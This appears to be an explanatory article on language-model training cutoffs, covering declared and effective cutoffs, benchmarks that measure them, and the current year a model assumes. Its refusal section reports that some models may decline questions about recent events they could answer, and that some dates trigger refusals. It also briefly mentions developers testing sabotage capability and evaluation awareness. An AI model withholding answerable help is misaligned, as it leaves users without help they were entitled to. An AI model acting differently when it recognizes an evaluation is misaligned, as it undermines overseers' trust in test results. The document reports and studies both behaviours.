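# Training cutoffs in language models: what a model cannot know, why it matters for safety, and what is done about it

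## What is a training cutoff, and why does a model stop learning there?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model learns to do this from a very large collection of text, its training data, which the developer stops adding to some time before release. The model's *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered the training data. The *declared cutoff* is the date the developer publishes. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 as the declared cutoff for the company's most capable model. Without a search engine, that model will answer a question about an event in June 2026 with a guess, a statement that it lacks the information, or an answer that was true in April.

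### How text becomes weights

A model's *weights* are the many billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into a prediction. Training means adjusting these numbers. What the model learns about the world is spread across them, so an engineer has no separate list of capitals or presidents to open and correct.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The training program cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and has the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the error is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11. Over a whole text the errors add up to

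L(w) = −Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

where w stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. The program works out in which direction each weight would have to move to make L smaller, moves all of them slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of text. Facts get into the weights as a by-product, because a model that carries the fact about Paris predicts sentences about France better. What a model can answer from its weights alone is its *parametric knowledge* ("parameter" is another word for weight). An event that happened after the last batch of text never produced an error, so no weight ever moved on its account.

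After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In *supervised fine-tuning (SFT)*, the developer trains it further on example requests paired with good answers, using much the same measure of error but far less text. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes next, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can be based on people's preferences between two answers or come from software. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a tuning service in which the customer supplies the reward function as Python code or uses another model as the judge.

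Nearly all new text about the world enters in pretraining, but later stages can add some. Someone who writes SFT examples in the spring of 2026 may mention what happened that spring. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), which tests where models' knowledge stops, notes that the texts, instructions and preferences used in training all carry knowledge from a particular time. Strictly, then, the training cutoff is the date of the latest text used in any stage. But a few late examples will not teach a model a whole season's news, which is one reason a declared cutoff can mislead.

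After the last stage of training, the developer saves the weights and copies them onto the servers that handle users' requests. These servers use the weights but do not change them. OpenAI lets customers lock in a "snapshot", a specific version of a model, so that its behavior stays the same.

### Three places an answer can come from

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.1 on October 15, 2026, "Which version of Gemini Flash is the newest?" Gemini Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists a cutoff of June 2026 in its overview of the model, *Claude Fable 5.1*. Google's changelog dates the general release of Gemini 3.5 Flash to May 19, 3.6 Flash to July 21, 3.7 Flash to August 13 and 3.8 Flash to September 2.

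Using only its weights, the best answer the model could give is "3.5". It might well name an older version, since a lot of text from earlier years presents earlier versions as the newest. By October even "3.5" is a poor answer, because Google deprecated that version on October 8 and now sends requests for it to 3.6 Flash.

Now suppose the user has pasted Google's August 13 announcement above the question. The announcement is part of the *context*, the text a model receives when it is used. The context also includes the user's messages and the *system prompt* (instructions that the developer or operator places before those messages). The model can now answer "3.7", although nothing in its weights supports that answer. The answer is closer but still wrong, because the announcement is also out of date.

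If the model has a search tool, it can request Google's changelog, read the entry for September 2 and answer "3.8". This is *retrieval*, in which software fetches a document at the time of use and places it in the context. The fetched page and the pasted one both reach the model through the context, but they differ in who chose them and how recent they are.

Whether a model has a search tool depends on the product and its settings. OpenAI lists web search and file search as tools that GPT-6 Astra supports through one of its programming interfaces. Anthropic's *Models overview* warns that a customer's administrator can disable web search, in which case a request that relies on it can fail. The same weights can therefore produce "3.8" in one office and "3.5" in another, and a user who sees only the answer may not be able to tell why.

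A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, although many people believe that the model learns from them as they talk to it. When a user corrects a mistake, the model gets the point right for the rest of the conversation because the software gives it the conversation so far, including the correction, with every new message. The model reads this text as context, and a new conversation starts without it. Some products keep notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, which can look even more like learning, but the notes are also context.

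A developer can still collect conversations and train on them, but this changes a later model or version, not the one in the conversation. According to an independent profile also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI trains on data from businesses that use its models through its programming interface only if they opt in. Customers can alter the weights of some models by running a separate training job, such as the one Google Cloud sells, but OpenAI does not offer that option for GPT-6 Astra.

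Product names add to the confusion. Google maintains an address called "gemini-flash-latest", which it pointed at Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A company whose software calls that address would have started getting a different model in May without changing its own code, because Google had replaced one fixed set of weights with another.

### Why developers do not simply keep training

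Mathematically, a developer could run the same procedure on last week's news. Pęzik and colleagues say major updates are rare because further training is impractical, especially for large base models (the models that pretraining produces), and because it risks damaging what the model has already learned. They state this as background and do not measure it.

Cost is one reason a model stops learning at its cutoff. Another round of pretraining occupies expensive hardware, and the developer then has to repeat at least some of the SFT and reinforcement learning, because training on raw text tends to pull a model back toward merely continuing text. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, at least for the richest companies. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026, so it can evidently afford to train often, but it seems not to have refreshed everything the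 model knows each time. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind's model card for the September version, says that users can expect updated information in some domains, while in others the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Plausibly, the later stages of training are cheap enough to repeat every few weeks, while fully renewing the pretraining text is not.

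Testing is another reason to stop training. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested the model on software engineering, mathematics, computer use and health care, among other areas. Its report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, also covers honesty, the capability for sabotage and whether the model recognizes that it is being evaluated. Anthropic writes there that these tests informed its decision to deploy the model under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, a tier of precautions in the company's safety policy. Such results apply to the weights that were tested. After another month of training, the developer would have to test again to learn whether they still hold. A developer that trained a model on the news every week would therefore have to evaluate it every week or rely on results from an earlier version.

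The damage Pęzik and colleagues refer to is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a model trains on new data. It can happen because the same weights serve many purposes. A change that lowers the error on this month's news can raise it on French grammar or tax law, and if the new data contains neither, training won't correct the increase. Researchers have methods for adding new facts to the weights with less harm, but their success has been mixed.

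Customers also want a model to stay the same once they have checked their software against it, so developers offer fixed versions called snapshots. Developers now mostly leave a released model unchanged, let it search for newer information, and later replace it with a successor.

### Declared cutoffs and release dates in late 2026

The table below covers six leading models and uses only dates their developers publish. The entry for Claude Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*. Most of the cutoffs are given only as a month, so the gap starts on the last day of that month and is the shortest that fits the published dates. An empty cell means the developer's page gives no date.

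| Model | Developer | Declared cutoff | Release date | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | April 30, 2026 | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | June 2026 | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | just under 2 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | | October 13, 2026 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind; Google | March 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 5 months |

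The independent profile of GPT-6 Astra gives the model's release date as September 3, 2026, which would make the gap about four months. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, according to the *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* page on Releasebot, a service that reposts the company's changelog.

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for each model. The "training data cutoff" is the date through which the training data runs, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. The two dates are the same for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has training data through July 2025, but its reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's documentation gives February 2025 in one place and July 2025 in another, likely because the first is the reliable knowledge cutoff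 and the second is the training data cutoff.

A newer model does not always have a later cutoff. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same declared cutoff as Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The gap between cutoff and release can also be much longer than those in the table. Google's *Gemini models* gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google launched on November 18, 2025, more than nine months later.

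### How old a model's knowledge is on a given day

For a user, the gap at release is only where the count starts. The age of a model's knowledge on any given day is that gap plus the time since release:

age = (release date − cutoff) + (today − release date)

Gemini 3.8 Flash was released five months after its training cutoff. On December 2, 2026, three months after its release, its knowledge is eight months old. In some domains, its knowledge may stop at January 2025, which would make it 19 months old at release and 22 months old in December.

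The release date cancels out of the sum, leaving today's date minus the cutoff. Keeping the two parts separate is still useful because different people control them. The developer decides how much time passes between the last text and the release, while the time since release grows for as long as customers keep using the model. Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027, when the model's knowledge will be 14 months old (2 + 12). For a customer who uses it equally often in every month of that year, its knowledge will be 8 months old on average (2 + 6), even though Fable 5.1 has one of the shortest gaps between cutoff and release in the table.

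## How can one tell where a model's knowledge really ends?

OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025 for anyone to download. The model has three different cutoff dates. OpenAI gives the cutoff as June 2024. The model's *self-reported cutoff*, the date it gives when a user asks where its knowledge ends, is September 2021. When Pęzik and colleagues tested it on questions about the news, its scores dropped for news from September 2023. That is its *effective cutoff*, the date at which tests show that a model's knowledge of a subject or source ends.

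The declared and effective cutoffs can both be right even when they differ, because the effective one depends on how much text the model saw about each period. It can therefore also vary by subject.

### Asking the model

Asking the model for its cutoff is the easiest method and the least reliable. Pęzik and colleagues list both a declared and a self-reported cutoff for 23 models. The self-reported date was earlier than the declared one for 17 models, the same for six, and later for none. Claude 3 Opus, for example, had a declared cutoff of August 2023 and a self-reported cutoff of 2021.

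A model has no record of its own training. When asked for its cutoff, it produces a likely answer based on the text it learned from, much of which describes older models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gives September 2021, which is also the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family behind the first version of ChatGPT. The newer model plausibly picked up the date from the many ChatGPT conversations that people posted online, though nobody has shown this. Developers can also teach a model a date during SFT or put one in the system prompt, in which case the model only repeats the declared cutoff.

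Better estimates come from testing how the model handles text with known dates. The verb tense it uses for an event is an easy but rough indicator, and the two methods below are more direct.

### Scoring old versions of the same page

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff". Their method needs no questions. It takes several dated versions of one document and measures which version the model predicts best, using *perplexity*:

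perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens in the document. The sum is the training error from the previous section, so perplexity is the average error per token, converted from a logarithm back into an ordinary number. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the document better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

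Suppose a town's web page contains the sentence "The mayor is" followed by a name that changes over the years. Suppose also that each word is one token, and that the model gives the first three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 in every version of the sentence.

| Version of the page (invented) | Name | Probability of the name | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Hale | 0.20 | 2.36 |
| 2021 | Osei | 0.50 | 1.88 |
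| 2023 | Lind | 0.05 | 3.34 |

The four probabilities for the 2021 version multiply to 0.08, and 0.08 to the power −1/4 is about 1.88. This is the lowest of the three, so the model's effective cutoff for the page is 2021.

The example also shows a weakness in the term, because a model can know some later facts. The model may well have read about Mayor Lind, just less often than about Mayor Osei. The lowest perplexity marks the version that dominates in the weights. The date of the dominant version still matters most to a user, because the model will tend to repeat that version.

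Cheng and colleagues did this with 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, using one version of each page per month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of perplexities and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1 so that they could compare the shapes of curves from models with very different overall perplexity.

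The method worked almost perfectly for three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Their curves were lowest around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The training data for RedPajama's models included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched close to four trillion tokens of training data across several collections. For each Wikipedia topic, they retrieved similar documents and matched each one to the monthly version of the article it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents came from versions older than 2023.

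Many of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers of open models draw on. The date on each collection shows when the software fetched the pages, but a page fetched in 2023 may contain a paragraph that someone copied from Wikipedia in 2016. A developer who adds the newest crawl to keep a model current therefore also adds a lot of old text.

Duplicates left in the training data make this worse. Developers try to delete repeated documents before training, but their software misses many copies that differ in trivial ways, such as spacing or citation numbers. RefinedWeb, another collection, excluded wikipedia.org altogether, but a model trained only on it still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

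Removing duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on the Pile without those repeats, the sharp low point at March 2020 was gone and the effective cutoff was earlier, because the extra copies were no longer there to outweigh the stray older ones.

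The findings cover models whose training data ended in 2023 or earlier, and developers may since have changed how they weight recent text. Outsiders would have trouble checking this, because the method needs the probability the model assigns to each token of a given text. Companies that sell access to closed models increasingly withhold even the probabilities of the tokens their models write. xAI says in its documentation that Grok 4.20 and newer models ignore requests for these probabilities.

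### Asking about the news, week by week

LLMLagBench, the benchmark Pęzik and colleagues published in November 2025, works on closed models too, because it uses only their answers. The researchers started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025 and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions from the most widely reported stories. They checked every question by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. Each question had to have an answer that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected questions like "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?", which can be answered with a calendar.

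Each model answers all the questions and is told not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 then compares each answer with the correct one and gives 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap and 2 for a full match. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

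To find the cutoff, the researchers order the scores by event date and use changepoint detection, which looks for places where the average changes abruptly. In the invented scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, the average drops after the fourth score.

1. Describe all eight with one average, which is 1. Measure the misfit by squaring each score's distance from the average and adding up the squares. The result is 6.
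2. Cut the series in two at every possible place and give each part its own average. The best cut comes after the fourth score, where the averages are 1.75 and 0.25 and the misfit falls to 1.5.
3. Charge a fixed penalty for every cut, say 2. This cut reduces the misfit by 4.5, so it is worth keeping.
4. Look for more cuts. The best remaining one reduces the misfit by only 0.25, less than the penalty, so the search stops.

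The penalty keeps the method from treating every lucky guess as a boundary. LLMLagBench uses an algorithm called PELT, which finds the best set of cuts without trying every combination. PELT does not require the number of cuts to be set in advance, which matters if a model's knowledge fades in steps.

All of LLMLagBench's questions come from eleven English-language news outlets, and about two-thirds of the questions come from British ones. The cutoff it finds is therefore a cutoff for English-language news. A model's knowledge of Polish tax law or of a programming library may end at a different date.

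### Three models and their dates

The table gives the results for three models that Pęzik and colleagues discuss in detail. The declared dates come from their paper. Where a model has several scores or refusal rates, they are for the periods before, between and after the breaks.

| | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date listed | August 20, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | August 5, 2025 |
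| Declared cutoff | November 2024 | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Self-reported cutoff | October or November 2023 | April 2024 | September 2021 |
| Breaks in the scores | November 18, 2024; January 1, 2025 | February 19, 2023; December 16, 2024 | September 3, 2023 |
| Average score (0 to 2) | 1.67 before the first break | 1.25; 0.93; 0.05 | 0.72; 0.19 |
| Refusals | 6.5%, rising to 77.0% | 28.7%; 46.8%; 95.1% | 5.9%; 32.2% |

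Grok-4 is the simple case. It answers well until the end of 2024, and then its scores fall and its refusals rise within about six weeks, close to the declared date. Only the self-reported cutoff is far off, by a year or more. (The paper gives it as November 2023 in the text and October 2023 in a table.)

The declared dates need some correction. OpenAI's model card, *gpt oss*, gives June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, and its developer page, *gpt oss 120b*, gives June 1, 2024. This makes the gap between the declared and effective cutoffs nine months instead of ten. For Grok-4, Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* also lists November 2024, but Oracle is a reseller and presumably got the date from xAI.

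In June 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote in its Transparency Hub, a set of public summaries about its models, that Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" up to March 2025. By October, Anthropic was listing January 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and March 2025 as the training data cutoff, although the model's weights had not changed. Pęzik and colleagues used the January date in their benchmark paper and found a gap of one month between it and the December 2024 break. If they had used the June statement, the gap would have been three months.

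Model size also affects the measured date. Google declares an August 2024 cutoff for both the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the last break in scores comes in May 2024 for the larger model and in January for the smaller one. The small model scores only 0.36 even before its break, so its score has little room to fall. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found the same effective cutoff for small and large models trained on the same data, although the small models gave noisier curves. A small model can apparently match the right version of a page without being able to answer questions about it.

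### The break in February 2023

Claude Sonnet 4's average falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, almost two years before its declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later text. They are cautious about this explanation for Sonnet 4, but in their conclusion they present as a finding that different training phases produce several partial cutoffs in one model.

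Their own results make this hard to believe as a general explanation. Of the 35 models in the paper, 11 have their first break on February 19 or 26, 2023. These 11 come from nine developers: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI. The models probably share some other cause, since they were released at various times in 2024 and 2025 and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same two weeks.

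The drop might occur because questions from late February 2023 onward happen to be harder, which would cause many models' scores to drop there. But Grok-4, Grok-3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash show no drop at that point. Harder questions should have lowered their scores too, though perhaps too little to outweigh the penalty for a cut.

Changes in the web itself might also explain the drop. An event from 2021 has had more time than one from 2023 to appear in encyclopedias, anniversary articles and summaries, so any crawl should cover it better. News sites have also become harder to collect. Cheng and colleagues mention that Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from its recent collections over copyright concerns and stopped fetching new ones. That newspaper supplied only 81 of the 1,713 questions, so its absence alone would not explain the drop. But if other publishers pulled out too,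 developers relying on the same public crawls would all have less news from the same period. Models from a developer with its own source of data, such as xAI with the posts on X, might not show the drop.

Gradual thinning would not by itself explain such a sharp break, and the paper does not establish the cause. One test would be to write new questions about the same weeks and check whether the break appears at the same date. Another would be to use a model whose training data is public and count how many documents mention each event. If the counts fall in February 2023, the cause is in the data. Pęzik and colleagues withhold their questions to keep them out of future training data, so anyone else who wants to run the second test on the same events would have to ask them for the questions.

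### When a refusal looks like missing knowledge

A model that writes "I don't know" gets no credit, whether it lacks the fact or was trained to avoid recent events. Pęzik and colleagues record refusals separately, but the breaks they report come from scores that include refusals.

The effect can be large. Suppose every refusal scores 0. Dividing the average score by the share of questions the model tried to answer then gives its average on those attempts alone:

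- Claude Sonnet 4 before February 2023: 1.25 / 0.713 ≈ 1.75
- Claude Sonnet 4 from February 2023 to December 2024: 0.93 / 0.532 ≈ 1.75
- GPT-OSS-120B before September 2023: 0.72 / 0.941 ≈ 0.77
- GPT-OSS-120B after September 2023: 0.19 / 0.678 ≈ 0.28

This calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that when Sonnet 4 did answer, it was as accurate after February 2023 as before. The whole drop comes from answering less often. Two explanations would produce the same scores. The model may have seen fewer of the later events and correctly declined the questions it couldn't answer. Or Anthropic's training may have made it more likely to decline questions about recent dates, even when the answers were in its weights.

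GPT-OSS-120B's answers themselves got worse, so it does seem to know less about events after September 2023. Its score of 0.28 is about what a model can get with no knowledge of the events. Pęzik and colleagues tested a Polish model, a version of Mistral Small 3.2 with further pretraining, on 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It got full marks on 7.9 percent of them and half marks on 10.7 percent, for an average score of roughly 0.27, which they attribute to guesses and grading errors. A model can guess correctly when a question has only two possible answers, such as who won a tennis match. The grader can also be too generous. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model may answer that he is still alive, which is wrong but sounds reasonable for a model that stopped learning before his death in March 2025.

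The original Mistral Small 3.2 refused nearly all the questions about 2025 and answered 15, all incorrectly. The other model shares most of its training but guesses at questions that the original declines to answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash may be a case of hidden knowledge. Google lists its cutoff as January 2025, but the model gives July 2024 when asked, and it refuses 99 percent of the questions about the period after its last break in June 2024. If Google's later training taught the model that its knowledge stops in mid-2024, its weights could contain another half-year of news that it never uses. But the same numbers would appear if the training data contained very little from those months.

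A better test would make the model choose one of four possible answers to each question, with no option to decline. On 200 such questions, a model with no knowledge would get about 50 right by luck, give or take 6, so a score of 80 would be strong evidence that it knew something. Measuring perplexity also avoids the problem of declined questions, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text and doesn't require an answer.

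### What developers publish

Anthropic goes further than OpenAI or xAI by giving a separate date for reliable knowledge. The two dates are six months apart for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but one month apart for Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2025. Google DeepMind's warning about Gemini 3.8 Flash serves a similar purpose, although it doesn't name the domains where the model's knowledge is older.

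But Anthropic's disclosure has become harder to follow. In October 2026, its models overview listed June 2026 as the cutoff for all four current models and referred readers to the Transparency Hub for the underlying reliable-knowledge and training-data dates. The hub's October 2 edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives no cutoff date for three of those models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, although its entries for models from 2025 include one. The fourth, Claude Fable 5.1, has both dates on its own page.

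Some of the older dates also conflict. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic writes in the hub that the public internet text in the training data runs up to May 2025, but on its help page that the training data ends in August 2025. The distinction between reliable knowledge and training data does not explain the conflict, because both dates describe the training data. The later text may have come from somewhere other than the public internet, or one of the pages may be wrong.

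OpenAI gives a single date for GPT-OSS-120B and doesn't indicate how thin the data becomes toward the end. xAI also gives a single date, and in its general documentation apparently only for its newest model. One copy of that page lists February 1, 2026 for Grok 4.5, and a later copy lists May 2026 for Grok 4.7 in the same place. A customer still using the older model would have to find its date elsewhere, and resellers can't always provide it. The "Training cut-off date" entry in Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* appears to be only a note that the provider has not supplied one.

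In the European Union, disclosure is partly a legal duty. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary reportedly asks for the latest date on which the developer collected training data and whether the developer continues to train the model on new data after that. Neither answer would tell users how well the model knows the final months before that date. For Claude Sonnet 4, the date would presumably be March 2025, but in the benchmark the model refused 95 percent of questions about events from mid-December 2024 onward.

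## Does a model know today's date, and what does it make of later events?

A language model has no clock. Many products put the current date in the system prompt, but without it a model can only go by what it learned in training, and training can leave it with two different dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) compares the year a model's grammar implies with the year the model states when asked.

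### The implied year and the stated year

To find the implied year, the researchers prompt the model with "In [year] there" for successive years and record the probabilities of the next word. That word is likely to be "was" or "were" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after "In 2045 there". The implied year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more probable than "was" and "were" together.

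| Opening (invented probabilities) | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| In 2022 there | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| In 2023 there | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| In 2024 there | 0.15 | 0.78 |

The implied year in this example is 2023. In the real models, these five words accounted for more than 90 percent of the probability on average, so ignoring all other words has little effect on the result.

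The researchers determine the stated year by asking the model for the current year in ten ways, such as "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year", and averaging the answers.

Models learn the two years at different stages of training. The researchers could track this in OLMo 2 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and copies of the model saved during training. OLMo 2's pretraining starts with a large collection of web text and ends with a smaller, more carefully chosen one. After the first collection, the implied year was 2021 for the smaller version of the model and 2022 for the larger. After the second, it was 2023 and 2024. Counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in the two collections gives 2020 and 2024. The implied year therefore seems to come from the tenses people use when they write about each year. An article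 from 2019 mostly uses the past tense for 2018 and the future tense for 2021, and the mix of all such sentences determines where the model switches from past to future.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) evidently teaches the smaller OLMo 2 model to give one consistent answer when asked the current year, and the years in the SFT examples largely determine which. Before SFT, the model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across wordings of the question. After SFT it answered 2023 every time, the most frequent year in the examples. When the researchers repeated SFT without any example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 every time. When they instead added 200 to every number from 1000 to 9999 in the examples, it answered 2223.

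The two years also work differently inside the model. In the larger OLMo 2, the researchers found a single direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that carries information about tense. When they replaced the value along this direction at the year's position in the sentence with the value from a sentence about another year, the verb changed to match the other year. They found no such common place for the stated year, because the parts of the model that mattered depended on how they worded the question.

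### How well verb tense reveals the cutoff

Across 13 base models, the implied year missed the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. A variant that included the month ("In 2023 March there") missed by 0.75 years on average. More than half of that error came from the larger OLMo 2, for which it gave January 2029. The average error for the other 12 models was less than five months.

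This comparison somewhat understates how well the perplexity method works, because Cheng and colleagues used it to date a model's version of Wikipedia rather than the end of its training data. For the models trained on the Pile, the method correctly dated the Wikipedia text to March 2020, but van Adrichem and colleagues count this as a six-month error because other text in the Pile runs to September 2020. To find out which mayor a model will name, one still needs the perplexity method or direct questions about mayors.

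Verb tense is better suited to checking a developer's declared cutoff, and it needs only one short opening per year. But an average error of ten months is large when developers declare their cutoffs to the month. Like perplexity, the method cannot be used where companies withhold token probabilities. The 13 models in the comparison were also base models, which companies often do not release.

### Telling a model what day it is

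Van Adrichem and colleagues tested which of the two years changes when a developer states the current year in the system prompt, as in "The current year is 2031". They used every year from 1900 to 2250. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, and editing the weights directly. The table shows the results for the smaller OLMo 2 model.

| Method | Stated year | Implied year |
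|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | correct for 50.7% of 351 years | correct for 1.4% |
| The same, after SFT with a year in the system prompt | correct for 94.6% | correct for 1.7% |
| SFT on examples with shifted years (8 target years) | within one year for all 8 | correct for 1 of 8 |
| Weight editing aimed at the stated year (8 target years) | correct for all 8 | stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
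| Weight editing aimed at the implied year (8 target years) | stayed at 2022 or 2023 | within six years for all 8 |

No method moved both years reliably. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on shifted years came closest, but only for targets near the model's original date. The implied year moved to 2040 when the target was 2041, but stayed at 2020 when the target was 1988.

The figures of 94.6 and 1.7 percent come from a single model with about a billion parameters, and results for larger models vary a lot. When the system prompt gave the year, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both always stated it correctly, but the implied year was correct for only 1.1 percent of the targets in the 9B model and 53.3 percent in the 27B model. Size does not explain the difference, since the figure was 36.2 percent for the 2-billion-parameter version and 0.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version. A prompt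 can move the implied year in some models, but it did not do so dependably in any model tested.

A complaint on Google's developer forum from April 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, shows what a split between two dates might look like to a user. While reviewing a long document, Gemini 2.5 correctly gave the current date as April 3, 2025. In the same sentence, it flagged the document for referring to events "in the future", including fires in January 2025 and a source published on March 25, although both dates had passed. A single complaint can't show that the implied year was responsible. The Stanford study doesn't show this either, because the implied year is a measure of verb choice. The researchers also tried to infer the current year from a model's factual knowledge, but got no clear answer.

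Changing the date in the system prompt also affects answers that have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested four open models on school subjects, mathematics, programming and following instructions. They changed only the date, and had the models always pick the most probable next token so that the same prompt gave the same answer. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3 percent, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. The total score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because roughly as many answers became right as became wrong.

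Some implausible dates lowered scores much more. A search through dates of any year found one in 3846 that lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the school-subject questions by 36.5 percentage points. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, a date in 1941 lowered the score by 18.8 points. Zahran and colleagues attribute these drops mostly to refusals that the dates triggered. The other four models had no statistically significant drops, and no model had one with the dates from 2024 to 2026 that the researchers scored.

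### Telling a model to forget what came later

Researchers sometimes want a model to reason as of an earlier date. Suppose an investor tests whether a language model can predict share prices, using prices from 2015. The model's pretraining data may include what happened to those shares, so a good score could come from memory. Training a new model on text up to 2014 would solve the problem, but it costs far more than instructing an existing model to ignore everything after 2014.

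Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such instructions on three kinds of questions. In the first, the model has to give a fact as it stood at the earlier date, such as who was president of the United States in 2022. In the second, it has to give the older meaning of a word. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The third kind asks about something that a later event changed. With a cutoff in 2018, a model asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place should answer 2020, the scheduled year, which requires it to ignore the pandemic even though the question does not mention it.

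The success rates, averaged over three models and two wordings of the instruction, were about 82.5 percent for facts, 70.0 percent for word meanings and 19.2 percent for the effects of later events. The table gives the results for two of these models and for two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each cell has one figure per wording.

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Effects of later events |
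|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86%, 87% | 75%, 69% | 14%, 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82%, 76% | 58%, 57% | 15%, 13% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 90%, 89% | 57%, 62% | 48%, 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84%, 85% | 67%, 67% | 72%, 70% |

The figures for word meanings are probably too high. Gao and colleagues convert each definition into a list of numbers representing its meaning and count a success if the instruction moves the model's definition any closer to the older meaning. An instruction that changed the wording at random might count as a success about half the time.

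The reasoning models do much better on the third kind of question, presumably because they can work out which later events an answer depends on. The results in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) fit this explanation. The paper tested two prompts that have a model recall relevant knowledge first, and reports the largest gains on questions where the later knowledge is only a cause of the answer.

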